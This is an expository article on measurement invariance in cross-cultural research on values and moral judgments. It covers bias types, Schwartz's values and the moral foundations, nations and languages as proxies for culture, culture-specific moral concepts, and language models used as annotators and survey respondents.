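# Measurement invariance of value labels and moral judgments across languages and cultures

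## What measurement invariance is and why value labels need it

A questionnaire, test or rating task used to compare groups has measurement invariance if people with the same standing on a trait give the same answers on average, whatever group they belong to. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, developed the idea for test scores and attitude scales. The same issue now arises for moral judgments and value labels produced in many languages by people and language models.

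Suppose two groups of raters read a short scenario in which a man finds out that his brother steals from work and reports him to the police. They then say whether reporting him was "a betrayal". Of those who read the original, 70% say it was, compared with 50% of those who read a translation into another language. This difference alone does not show that the first group cares more about loyalty to family.

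Maybe it does, but the gap could have other causes. The second language's word for betrayal may cover only treason and adultery, so raters who disapprove of the man just as strongly would not use it. The translator may have turned "reports him" into something milder. The first group may be churchgoers in their sixties and the second university students, in which case the same gap might well appear between such groups within either country. Or the second group may be less inclined to say yes to any question. Any of these would produce the same two percentages, and recruiting ten times as many raters would only measure the 20-point gap more precisely without explaining it.

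### Same standing, same expected answer

How much a person cares about loyalty is a latent variable, a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from several answers. Each question, statement or scenario that produces an answer is called an item. The story of the two brothers is one item. Others might concern an employee who sells a firm's plans to a rival, or a player who leaves for the opposing team. Researchers cannot separate the explanations above with a single item, but with several they can at least see whether the two groups differ on all of them or only on the one with the awkward translation.

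Two numbers describe how an item relates to the latent variable. The loading is how much the answer changes as the latent variable rises. The intercept is the expected answer when the latent variable is zero, a reference point that the analyst sets, often at the average of one group. Yes/no answers have a threshold instead of an intercept, which is how much a person must care about loyalty before saying yes. If the translator picks too strong a word for "betrayal", raters must care more about loyalty before they say yes, so the threshold goes up. If the translator picks a word that has little to do with family loyalty, the loading goes down, because the answer no longer depends much on how the rater feels about loyalty.

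The psychometrician Mellenbergh gave the general definition, which *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* sets out formally. It amounts to

P(answers | standing, group) = P(answers | standing)

for every group and every standing on the latent variable. The upright bar means "given". The left side is the probability of the various answers when we know both a person's standing and the person's group. The right side is the probability when we know only the standing. If the two are equal, then learning which language a rater speaks adds nothing to a prediction that already takes into account how much the rater cares about loyalty. Group membership may still affect the answers, but only by way of the latent variable.

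As Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, invariance means that groups' scores are comparable, even if they differ a great deal. Without invariance, two groups can have identical scores but differ on the trait, because a difference in how the items work can hide a difference in what people value.

### Structure, associations, means

Some comparisons need more invariance than others, so researchers usually establish it in steps. The weakest level is configural invariance, which means that the same items form the same factors in each group. A factor is the latent variable that a set of items has in common. Suppose that scenarios about family and scenarios about country form one factor in one language but two in the other. Then there is no single "loyalty" on which to compare the two groups. If configural invariance holds, a researcher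 may say only that the concept has the same structure in both groups. Leitgöb and colleagues allow no comparison of scores at this level.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings across groups, so a given increase in concern for loyalty changes the answers by the same amount in each group. Researchers can then compare how this concern relates to other variables, such as whether it rises with age more steeply in one country than in another. Strictly, they can compare covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients, since a correlation also depends on how much each group varies. They still cannot compare average levels. Van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), in *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment*, compare this to having one thermometer in Celsius and another in Kelvin. A rise of ten degrees is the same on both, but the zero points lie 273 degrees apart, and someone who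 did not know that could not use the readings to tell which of two rooms was warmer. In cross-cultural research, the corresponding offset is rarely known.

Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, or equal thresholds where the answers are yes or no. A researcher may compare means only once it holds. The example of the two brothers needs this level because "the first group cares more about loyalty" is a claim about means. So is almost every claim that people in one culture value security more than people in another. Such claims are the most popular kind of conclusion, and they require the most from the data.

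Exact invariance is also an ideal. Borsboom notes in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?* (2006) that the difference between two groups' item parameters can take any value, and only zero counts as invariance. Given a large enough sample, a significance test will probably flag every item in every questionnaire. But in the simulations in *Non-equivalence of measurement in latent variable modeling of multigroup data*, ignoring departures from invariance could substantially change the comparison between groups even when the departures were not extreme. The importance of a departure depends on its size relative to the difference the researcher wants to report, though some survey researchers dispute that a failed test should stop a comparison at all.

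### Where the failures come from

Cross-cultural psychologists sort the causes of non-invariance into construct, method and item bias. Construct bias occurs when the concept itself differs between groups. The standard example from van de Vijver and Tanzer is filial piety, the conduct expected of a good son or daughter. In Chinese societies it includes readiness to support one's parents financially in old age, which is marginal to the Western idea. A questionnaire built on the Western concept therefore leaves out part of what Chinese respondents mean, while one built on the Chinese concept includes items that are uninformative for Western respondents. If "betrayal" in the second language covers only treason and adultery, the brothers' case involves construct bias, and a better translation of the scenario will not fix it.

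Method bias comes from how a study samples people, presents its questions or collects the answers. The churchgoers and students are an example, and so is the group that is slow to say yes. People's response habits can also depend on the scale's format. In a study by Hui and Triandis that van de Vijver and Tanzer describe, Hispanic respondents chose the extremes of a five-point scale more often than White Americans did, but this tendency disappeared on a ten-point scale. In *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research*, He and van de Vijver (2012) report that another response style, acquiescence, or the habit of agreeing with statements in general, is more frequent among people of low socioeconomic status from collectivistic cultures. He and van de Vijver warn that correcting for such habits statistically may also remove real cultural differences.

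Method bias tends to affect all the items at once. If raters in one country say yes a little more readily to every scenario, all their answers shift together, and the data look much as they would if people in that country cared more about loyalty. Comparing the items with one another will not reveal the bias, so detecting it takes evidence from outside the questionnaire or a different way of asking the questions.

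Item bias, also called differential item functioning (DIF), is easier to catch, since it affects a single item. Borsboom describes a dementia screening test in which patients repeat the phrase "no ifs, ands, or buts". The Spanish version is a faithful translation but much easier to say, and several teams using different statistical methods found that the item favoured Spanish speakers. Other items on the test favoured English speakers, and the total score came out almost unbiased because the errors happened to cancel. An item can also fail because its content does not apply. He and van de Vijver mention a questionnaire with the statement "I never make a long trip without checking the safety of my car", which means little to students who have no car.

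All of these are properties of a comparison between groups. Van de Vijver and Tanzer note that an instrument may be biased when comparing Germans and Japanese but unbiased when comparing Germans and Danes. So a questionnaire or set of labels can be called invariant only for particular groups.

### Schwartz's values and the moral foundations

Two category systems supply most of the value labels in this field. The first comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. His 1992 theory has ten basic values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same range of values into 19.

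| Value (1992) | Goal | Refined values (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources; face |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
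| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Tradition |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Dependability; caring |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Humility, the recognition of one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, makes the nineteenth.

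The values form a circle in which neighbours have compatible motivations and opposites conflict, so an action that serves novelty and independence will often go against security and tradition. Schwartz compares the circle to the continuum of colours and calls his own partition of it arbitrary. If conformity shades gradually into tradition, two careful annotators may draw the line between them in different places without either being wrong.

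Researchers measure the values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short descriptions of a person, such as "Obeying all the laws is important to her", and rate on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) describes the 57-item version, in which three items measure each of the 19 values.

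Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, describes the concerns people bring to judgments of right and wrong. It began with five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory holds that these are available everywhere but cultures build different moralities on them. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, give an example from earlier fieldwork in India, where Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Someone who does not know about death pollution would be unlikely to see the haircut as a matter of purity. The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items, some on how relevant a concern is to the respondent's moral thinking and some on agreement with moral statements. Atari and colleagues used data from 25 populations to replace it with a new questionnaire that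 splits fairness into equality and proportionality, making six foundations.

The labels in the two systems do not correspond one to one. The brothers' scenario is plainly about loyalty in the second system. The first has no loyalty value, and its nearest label is probably benevolence, which means devotion to the people one is close to.

### Self-reports, labels and model outputs

Both systems and the theory of invariance started as accounts of what people say about themselves. A respondent answers several items, the latent variable is a property of that respondent, and the researcher learns how the items work from how answers vary across hundreds of respondents. Value labels on texts instead measure a property of the text, and the annotator is part of the measuring instrument. For example, *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) contains 9,324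 arguments that annotators marked for 54 values.

For value labels, the definition has to refer to texts that express a value to the same degree, rather than people "with the same standing". Invariance then means that such texts have the same chance of getting the label, whoever reads them. The dataset's creators warn that an annotator from one culture may misread the values in a text from another. All the annotators had a Western background, according to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), so there is no way to check this. Translation can also be a factor. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) reports that in a later dataset of news articles and political manifestos, labeled with the 19-value list, only about 14% of the sentences in the English release were written in English. The rest are machine translations from eight other languages.

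Annotators also disagree when culture is not the obvious reason. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), pairs of annotators chose one of Schwartz's ten values for each of 1,000 short Russian texts and agreed 62.4% of the time. A study across languages therefore has to show that disagreement between cultures is larger than this or runs in a consistent direction. The methods psychometricians use on test items can help show this. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) applied them to raters in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* and found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments aimed at their own racial group.

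The scenario of the two brothers falls between these cases, because a rater who calls the report to the police a betrayal is partly classifying a story and partly revealing a moral outlook. Before they test anything, analysts need to decide whether to treat the raters as the thing measured and the scenarios as items, or the other way round.

A language model can fill either role. As an annotator, it raises much the same problems as a person does. When two models assigned Schwartz's values to the morals of stories, *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) found that they differed less in how they ranked the texts than in how much evidence they needed before applying a label. This difference in thresholds makes label counts incomparable even where the rankings agree. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), three frontier models sorted 239 World Values Survey items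 into moral foundations with fairly high agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect), but three models with similar training could agree on a reading that annotators in Lagos or Jakarta would reject.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) gives models the same questions, scales and labels that people answered in the European Social Survey, but identical wording does not make the models' answers the same kind of data as people's. When one model answers a question a hundred times, the variation is sampling noise, not differences among a hundred people. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten value-survey questions to twelve models, most of them small, and compared the noise from random sampling and prompt rewording with the spread between models. The noise was larger in 42% of the usable model-question pairs.

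The theory still does not hold when many models are compared the way one would compare many people. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested 56 models on a personality inventory in which some items point towards a trait ("I worry about things") and others away from it ("I keep my cool"). People who agree with the first kind tend to disagree with the second, but models that gave higher ratings to one kind also gave higher ratings to the other. A general tendency to answer towards one end of the scale accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. This tendency was weaker in the more capable models but still present. The study did not test value questionnaires, which might be less affected. But every item in the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire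 describes something as important to a person, so a model that values everything and a model that tends to choose high numbers would look the same in the raw answers.

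## Choosing the groups to compare: nation and language as stand-ins for culture

An invariance test compares groups that researchers have chosen beforehand. Researchers who study values almost always choose countries or languages, and then describe the results as differences between cultures. Country and language are easily recorded proxies for culture, which is hard to record. If the proxy is poor, a questionnaire may pass every invariance test and the comparison may still be between the wrong groups.

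### Why countries and languages

Researchers use nation as a stand-in for culture mainly because it is convenient. Large surveys such as the European Social Survey and the World Values Survey recruit a separate sample in each country, so every respondent has a country code. National culture scores are also free to look up. In 1980, the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede published a set that rates countries on individualism, power distance (how far people accept inequality of power as normal) and other dimensions. Later researchers often used these scores instead of running their own surveys. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, give examples of this practice, including a study whose authors sorted participants into high and low power distance by country of origin.

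Researchers who study language models adopted the same sources. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (Mwesigwa, 2025) reports that most papers in recent surveys of the field draw on methods such as Hofstede's dimensions and the World Values Survey. These data are organized by country, so researchers who compare a model's answers with them tend to make comparisons between the model and countries. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) lists other stand-ins for culture, including food, rituals, emotions and conversational style. It also reports that Wu and colleagues surveyed 105 cultural benchmarks and found them concentrated on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories.

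Language is even easier to record than nationality. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, point out that a question always comes in some language, but the user's beliefs and local institutions go unmentioned unless someone states them. A team that already has a questionnaire in eight translations can also use them as eight groups to compare.

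### What the proxies hide

National borders may have little to do with shared customs. Taras and colleagues mention Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. A Nigerian average combines peoples with separate histories and is dominated by the largest of them. Even where a country has a recognisable outlook, plenty of its people may reject it. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) discusses the finding that ChatGPT tended to frame gun control as a matter of individual liberty. This is a typically American position, but many Americans put public safety first.

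Language is also an imprecise stand-in for culture. Bui and colleagues note that a medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. For English, Oh and colleagues cite a study in which annotators from the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech.

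The two proxies can also put the same people in different groups. A family in Berlin that speaks Turkish at home counts as German in a dataset sorted by country and as Turkish in one sorted by language. Neither label helps much in predicting how the grandparents and the grandchildren rank tradition against independence. In a multilingual country such as Switzerland, the national average combines answers to German, French and Italian questionnaires, so it includes any differences the translators introduced.

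### How much of the variation lies between countries

Country is a good proxy, Taras and colleagues argue, if people within a country have similar values and people in different countries have different ones. One number covers both conditions:

share between countries = variance of country means / (variance of country means + variance within countries)

A share of 1 would mean that everyone within each country gives the same answer, and a share of 0 would mean that all countries have the same average.

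In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) compared value priorities across countries using three datasets covering about 169,000 people. The data came from Schwartz's original survey of students and teachers in 67 countries, the Portrait Values Questionnaire with representative samples in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity varied as one would expect if each country's people shared a distinct outlook. Country may therefore be a reasonable proxy for culture when comparing some values and a bad one for others.

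Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and estimated that 16–21% of the variation was between countries, depending on the dimension. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis with a range of 10–30%, and a re-analysis of Hofstede's own data in which country explained only 1–7% of the variance in people's answers. The estimates differ partly because one person's answer to one question contains a lot of noise, all of which counts as variation within the country. Taras and colleagues used sample averages, in which individual noise largely cancels but differences between samples, such as students and managers, remain.

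Suppose the share is 10%, and set the total variance to 1. The country means then have a standard deviation of √0.1, or 0.316, and the variance within each country is 0.9. Now pick one person at random from a country whose mean is one standard deviation (of country means) above average, and another from an average country. On average the first person scores 0.316 higher. But the difference between two such people has a variance of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and so a standard deviation of 1.342. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that the first person really does score higher is

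Φ(0.316 / 1.342) = Φ(0.236) ≈ 0.59

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a given point. Someone who always bet on the person from the higher-scoring country would lose about four bets in ten. With a share of 20% the chance rises only to 64%.

With 1,000 people from each country, however, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.04. A gap of 0.316 is more than seven times that, so researchers can be quite sure it is not due to sampling error. But a modest fault in the questionnaire could produce a gap of this size. A translation that raises everybody's score in one country by a tenth of the total standard deviation would account for nearly a third of it.

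Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, apply a similar ratio to whole surveys. Their measure, cultural F<sub>ST</sub>, comes from population genetics, with survey questions in the role of positions on the genome and answers in the role of gene variants. For a yes/no question it is

F<sub>ST</sub> = (H<sub>T</sub> − H<sub>g</sub>) / H<sub>T</sub>

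Here H<sub>T</sub> is how often two people from the combined population give different answers, and H<sub>g</sub> is how often two people from the same group do. In the example of the man who reports his brother to the police, 70% of one group and 50% of the other called it a betrayal. Two members of the first group therefore disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and two members of the second disagree 50% of the time. If the groups are equally large, H<sub>g</sub> is the average of these, 46%. In the combined population 60% call it a betrayal, so H<sub>T</sub> is 48%. F<sub>ST</sub> is then 0.02 / 0.48, or about 0.04, which means that a 20-point gap puts only about 4% of the variance between the groups.

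Muthukrishna and colleagues average this figure over many questions from the World Values Survey, with 170,247 respondents in 80 countries. Because the measure compares whole distributions, it can distinguish countries that have the same averages. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on Hofstede's individualism scale, but beliefs vary more within Brazil. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* gives the distances between the United States and the home countries of foreign students on an American MBA programme, which range from 0.025 to 0.192. Even for the most distant country, then, most of the variation lay within the two populations. The measure treats all differences in answers as cultural, so if a question has been badly translated into Turkish, the error counts as cultural distance.

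### Are nations the right units?

Defenders of national comparisons can accept most of these numbers. Hofstede acknowledged that country accounted for just 4.2% of the variance in the original survey answers, and replied to critics that the scores describe nations and should not be used for individuals. Inferring a person's values from a national average is an ecological fallacy. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) makes the same criticism of writers who use national averages to describe organisations or consumer segments.

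Michael Minkov and Hofstede later used regions as their units and argued that regions mostly cluster with others in the same country. According to *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Akaliyski and colleagues go further in their 2021 paper and regard nations as powerful cultural units around which individuals organise, with a stronger effect than demographic differences within a country or religions that cross borders. A plausible mechanism is that school systems, media and political institutions tend to stop at the border, which Taras and colleagues grant even though they reach the opposite conclusion about nations.

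National scores can also describe the setting a person lives in. *The Relevance of Culture* combines Hofstede's individualism scores with individual answers about political trust, and cites a 47-country replication to support the scores. This is defensible if the claim is about people who live in individualist countries, but not if it is about people who are individualists themselves.

Anthropologists have a more basic objection to treating the nation-state as a culture. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 hand-picked benchmarks for language models and marked six as doing this. One of them, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Another, LLM-GLOBE, uses Arabic to represent "Middle Eastern culture". Six may be an undercount, since the paper does not mark NormAd, which covers etiquette in 75 countries.

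AlKhamissi and colleagues see culture as something people enact and argue about, so better sampling would not satisfy this critique. Even a perfectly accurate average of national attitudes would leave out most of culture. They want benchmark designers to record disagreement as data and compare how people use an idea such as authority or kinship in legal, religious and everyday talk. They still keep the nation as "one layer among many".

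The two sides are partly making different claims, one about averages and one about meanings, and both can be true. They also disagree on a factual question, whether class, occupation or religion would make better groups than nations. Taras and colleagues think several of them would, and suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. Seven occupational categories accounted for about half the variance in power distance, far more than country did, although country accounted for more of the variance in the dimension that Hofstede called masculinity (18.5% against 12.8%).

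The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the samples came from whatever studies were available, and the average respondent was 29 with 14 years of education. Taras and colleagues also report that economic freedom, corruption and long-term unemployment work better than country for grouping people. But these are characteristics of a country in a given period, so grouping people by them mostly means grouping countries.

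### Country and social position in the same analysis

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* compares the two on much better samples, but it explains people's agreement with language models rather than their values. The respondents are the 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel who took part in the 2023–24 wave of the European Social Survey. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral answered 47 of the survey's questions on values and opinions, 20 times each. The prompts were in English and did not ask the models to speak for any particular group.

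The researchers took each model's most frequent answer and measured its distance from each respondent's answer as a fraction of the scale. A respondent's agreement score is one minus that distance, averaged over the questions that all ten models answered. The average score was between 0.58 and 0.75, depending on the model.

Averaged across models, agreement was highest for Sweden and lowest for Bulgaria, a gap of 0.090. Gaps between social groups were smaller. Agreement was about 0.051 higher for Protestants than for Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and 0.039 higher for people who felt most comfortable on their household income than for those who felt least comfortable. It was also higher for people with more education and for white-collar workers. Women and men differed by only 0.010. These social comparisons pool respondents from all the countries, so the religious gap probably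 reflects part of the national one, because Eastern Orthodox respondents live mostly in eastern and south-eastern Europe.

To test whether the national gaps come from differences in education, income and similar factors, the researchers reweighted each country's respondents so that all countries had roughly the same social mix. The gaps hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country means fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

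They then tried to predict each person's agreement score. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variance, depending on the model, which was at least as much as all 15 social attributes together. Country and attributes combined explained between 28% and 43%. A method that let the effect of attributes such as education differ by country predicted scores only slightly better, so social position seems to affect them in much the same way across Europe.

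When they used only the 21 questions from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, country explained much less than before for most models, and for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models it explained much less than the social attributes did. The full set includes questions on adoption by same-sex couples and on European unification, where answers may reflect a country's politics and media. Whether people think it matters more to be creative or to follow rules seems to depend less on where they live, which fits what Fischer and Schwartz found. So whether country looks important depends partly on how a researcher defines "values".

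Interpreting the national gaps also requires scalar invariance, because an agreement score compares raw answers. The study cites earlier work on the Portrait Values Questionnaire in its support, but that work found metric invariance, which is weaker. If the Bulgarian wording of a few items draws milder answers, Bulgaria's score will move even if Bulgarians and Swedes have the same values. Comparing rich and poor Bulgarians who answered in the same language avoids this problem.

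### Matching the groups to the claim

No single grouping is right for every purpose. The table sets out which one suits which kind of claim.

| Claim | Suitable groups | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How important a value is in a population on average, or how it relates to national laws or wealth | Countries, with representative samples | Readers apply the average to individuals |
| What a particular person values | None, if the person can be asked; otherwise country together with age, education, religion and so on | Country alone is little better than a guess |
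| Whether a translated scenario or label works like the original | Languages, with speakers from more than one country | If each language comes from one country, wording and country cannot be separated |
| What a minority or diaspora values | That community, sampled on purpose | In a national sample it is too small to analyse |
| Whose answers a model's answers resemble | Country and social position together | A difference in wording looks like disagreement |

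Sampling within each group is also a problem, because university students from two countries may resemble each other more than the countries' general populations do.

However they group people, researchers should test invariance within each country before comparing countries. They should start with groups that answered the same wording, such as people with and without a degree, or younger and older people. If loadings or intercepts differ between these groups, translation cannot be the reason, and the national average will depend on the mix of people in the country.

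Suppose that graduates take "betrayal" in a narrower sense than other people do. Among those who care equally about loyalty, 50% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates say that the man betrayed his brother. Then 58% will say so in a country where 20% of people have a degree, and 54% in a country where 60% do. The countries differ by four points even though their people care equally about loyalty and the translation is perfect.

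Researchers can also use countries with several languages to help separate the effects of language and nation. For example, they can compare French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss, then add respondents from France and Germany. If an item's intercept differs between the languages in the same way within Switzerland as between France and Germany, the wording is the first explanation to consider, though German-speaking Swiss and Germans also share books and television, which could contribute to the difference. If the intercept differs between speakers of the same language in different countries, national customs or institutions are the more likely cause. Experimenters can cross language and country in a similar way when they prompt a model.

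Passing an invariance test within each country does not guarantee that scores can be compared between countries. Everyone in a within-country test reads the same wording and shares any nationwide habit of choosing extreme answers, so the test cannot reveal the effect of either.

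## Choosing the value categories: shared lists and culture-bound moral concepts

Most teams that label moral texts in several languages translate a ready-made list, usually Schwartz's values or the moral foundations. Every text then gets a label from that list or no label at all. If readers in one of the cultures would have sorted the texts differently, the labels will not show it. An invariance test will not show it either, because it can only examine categories on the list. Teams therefore need separate evidence for their choice of categories before they test for invariance.

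### Emic and etic

The linguist Kenneth Pike coined "etic" and "emic" in the 1950s from "phonetic" and "phonemic". A phonetic description records sounds in terms meant for any language, while a phonemic description records only the differences that matter to speakers of one language. The p in "pin" comes with a puff of air and the p in "spin" does not. English speakers treat them as the same sound, but in Hindi swapping them can turn one word into another. By analogy, an etic category is meant to apply everywhere, and an emic category follows the distinctions that members of one culture make. According to *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020), anthropologists took up the terms in the 1960s, and scholars have argued about them ever since.

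Berry (1989), in *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived Etics*, described a tension between psychologists who study one culture intensively and those who compare many, and proposed a way to combine their work. Researchers start by applying a concept from their own culture to another without knowing whether it fits, which makes it an imposed etic. They then study the other culture on its own terms to find the concepts its members use in the same area of life. Researchers can compare the cultures only where the two sets of concepts overlap, and Berry called this overlap a derived etic. By this standard, a translated list of values remains an imposed etic until someone has looked for local concepts.

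*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) describes two personality inventories that psychologists built in roughly this way. The South African inventory draws on how speakers of the country's 11 official languages describe people. It kept four of the five traits in the standard Western model largely intact, but split the content of the fifth, agreeableness, into two new factors, one for considerate and helpful conduct and one for quarrelling and fault-finding. The Chinese inventory has a factor for saving face, keeping the peace and returning favours, which the Western model lacks. Both inventories kept most of the imported list and changed one part of it. But developing an inventory locally does not guarantee comparable scores. Sheppard and colleagues reviewed 233 publications and found no instrument with full scalar invariance across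 cultures.

### Moral concepts that fit the lists badly

The most basic category in this field is "immoral". In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) asked 609 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". Killing was among the ten most common kinds of example in Canada and Australia, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it. The reverse was true of spitting in the street.

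In a second study, 480 students sorted the same 26 behaviours into "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" and "not wrong at all". Among the Canadians and Australians, 81% called killing a person immoral, compared with 42% of the Beijing students. For spitting in the street, the figures were 11% and 70%. The other 58% of the Beijing students chose the middle option for killing, perhaps because they regard murder as a matter for the criminal law. If a dataset had offered only "immoral" and "not immoral", these students would have had no good answer, and some might have chosen "not immoral" for an act they thought was wrong.

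In the third study, 443 Americans and mainland Chinese rated how harmful and how uncivilised each behaviour was. The share of Americans who called a behaviour immoral correlated at 0.92 with its harmfulness and 0.75 with its incivility. Among the Chinese participants, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.83. Yet the two groups largely agreed on which behaviours were harmful (a correlation of 0.80), so the main difference was in what they counted as immoral. Correlations over 26 behaviours are imprecise, but comparisons within each person's ratings showed the same pattern. On a six-point scale, Americans rated the behaviours they called immoral 1.65 points more harmful and 0.69 points more uncivilised than those they called merely wrong. For the Chinese participants, the gaps were 0.36 and 0.84.

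A poor translation does not explain this. The Chinese questionnaire used *bu daode*, the standard dictionary equivalent of "immoral". When Buchtel and colleagues asked 16 bilingual students to translate "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode*, and another 31 all preferred it to a word closer to "evil". Hong Kong students answered the questionnaire with the same Chinese word, yet their answers fell between those of the Beijing and Western students. On average, they differed from Beijing students by 15 percentage points per behaviour and from Western students by 14, while Beijing and Western students differed by 26.

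Chinese raters' use of "immoral" depends only weakly on harm, so researchers cannot make the two sets of ratings comparable by correcting for a higher harm threshold. More specific labels do not solve the problem either. An annotator using the moral foundations list has no obvious label for a man who spits in the street. Purity could apply because spit is disgusting, care because it spreads disease, and authority because there are rules against it. Schwartz's conformity fits better, but the refined list splits it into obeying rules and not upsetting people, and the annotator has to choose between them.

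Mongolian acquired a word for "moral" only at the start of the Soviet era, when *yos surtakhuun* was coined for the European idea, which arrived through Russian. *Yos* is an old word for custom or the proper way of doing things, such as entering a yurt or holding a bowl, and *surtakhuun* means roughly "things that have been taught". Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, asked 95 people, mostly students, to list behaviours that are *yos surtakhuun* or the opposite. Respect came first among the *yos surtakhuun* behaviours, mentioned by 41% of people, and disrespect came first among the opposites, mentioned by 33%. Only two people mentioned killing. In an earlier study that used the same method, 82% of Americans listed killing as immoral, while Chinese participants most often listed being loud, littering and spitting.

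Such lists record what comes to mind, which may be only a small part of what people condemn. The average Mongolian list had three entries, and the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire. *Are there different moral domains?* by Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa used a different method and got a different result. It counted an act as a moral transgression if participants thought it wrong whatever an authority said, and wrong in other places too. By this test, Mongolians moralised all five domains of moral foundations theory. Mongolian annotators can therefore probably use the standard labels, but no single label covers respect.

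*Khündlekh*, translated as "respect", applies to parents and elders and to the natural environment, which in Mongolian belief has spirit owners. Berniūnas tentatively suggests that it also extends to not being a nuisance to others. An annotator would have to put respect for elders under authority, respect for nature under purity or Schwartz's universalism, and not being a nuisance under conformity. The resulting dataset would record the most prominent Mongolian concern only as modest amounts of several other concerns.

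Experiments on moral judgment have the same problem when their questions contain the word "moral". *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* criticises a study of small-scale and Western societies for using the word more than a hundred times without discussing which local notion, if any, corresponds to it.

In *Foundations of morality in Iran*, Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020) report six studies with 1,945 participants. They tested a Persian translation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, compared Iranians with Americans and interviewed Iranians about their moral values. The interviews pointed to *qeirat*, a set of values about guarding and protecting female relatives, romantic partners, the wider family and the country. After studying how *qeirat* relates to other variables, they concluded that it is a moral foundation in Iran in addition to the original five.

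Suppose a text describes a man who confronts a stranger for following his sister home. An annotator could label it loyalty, care or, if the man worries about her modesty, purity. With Schwartz's list, the annotator would choose between benevolence and security. Each label covers part of the man's motive, but none covers guarding and protecting together.

"Honour" could serve as an English name for the missing category, but it has associations of its own. *Who can I count on*, a comparison of honour in the United States and Iran, found that Iranians who endorsed honour values did not more strongly prefer to rely on themselves, contrary to the study's prediction. It is also unclear whether *qeirat* is a value. *Gheirat as a Complex Emotional Reaction to Relational Boundary Violations* (Razavi, Shaban-Azad and Srivastava, 2023) studies it as an emotion. A character can feel *qeirat* in a story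 that treats the feeling as foolish, so a scheme that includes the label has to tell annotators whether to mark the feeling or the endorsement of it.

### Two kinds of authority under one label

The standard lists include filial piety only within broader categories. Schwartz's original survey includes honouring parents and elders under conformity. On the moral foundations list, a son who obeys his father comes under authority, as does an employee who obeys a manager. Supporting his father in old age, which is central to the Chinese concept, is more likely to be labelled care. Confucian ethics has separate words for duty to parents (*xiào*) and loyalty to institutions (*zhōng*).

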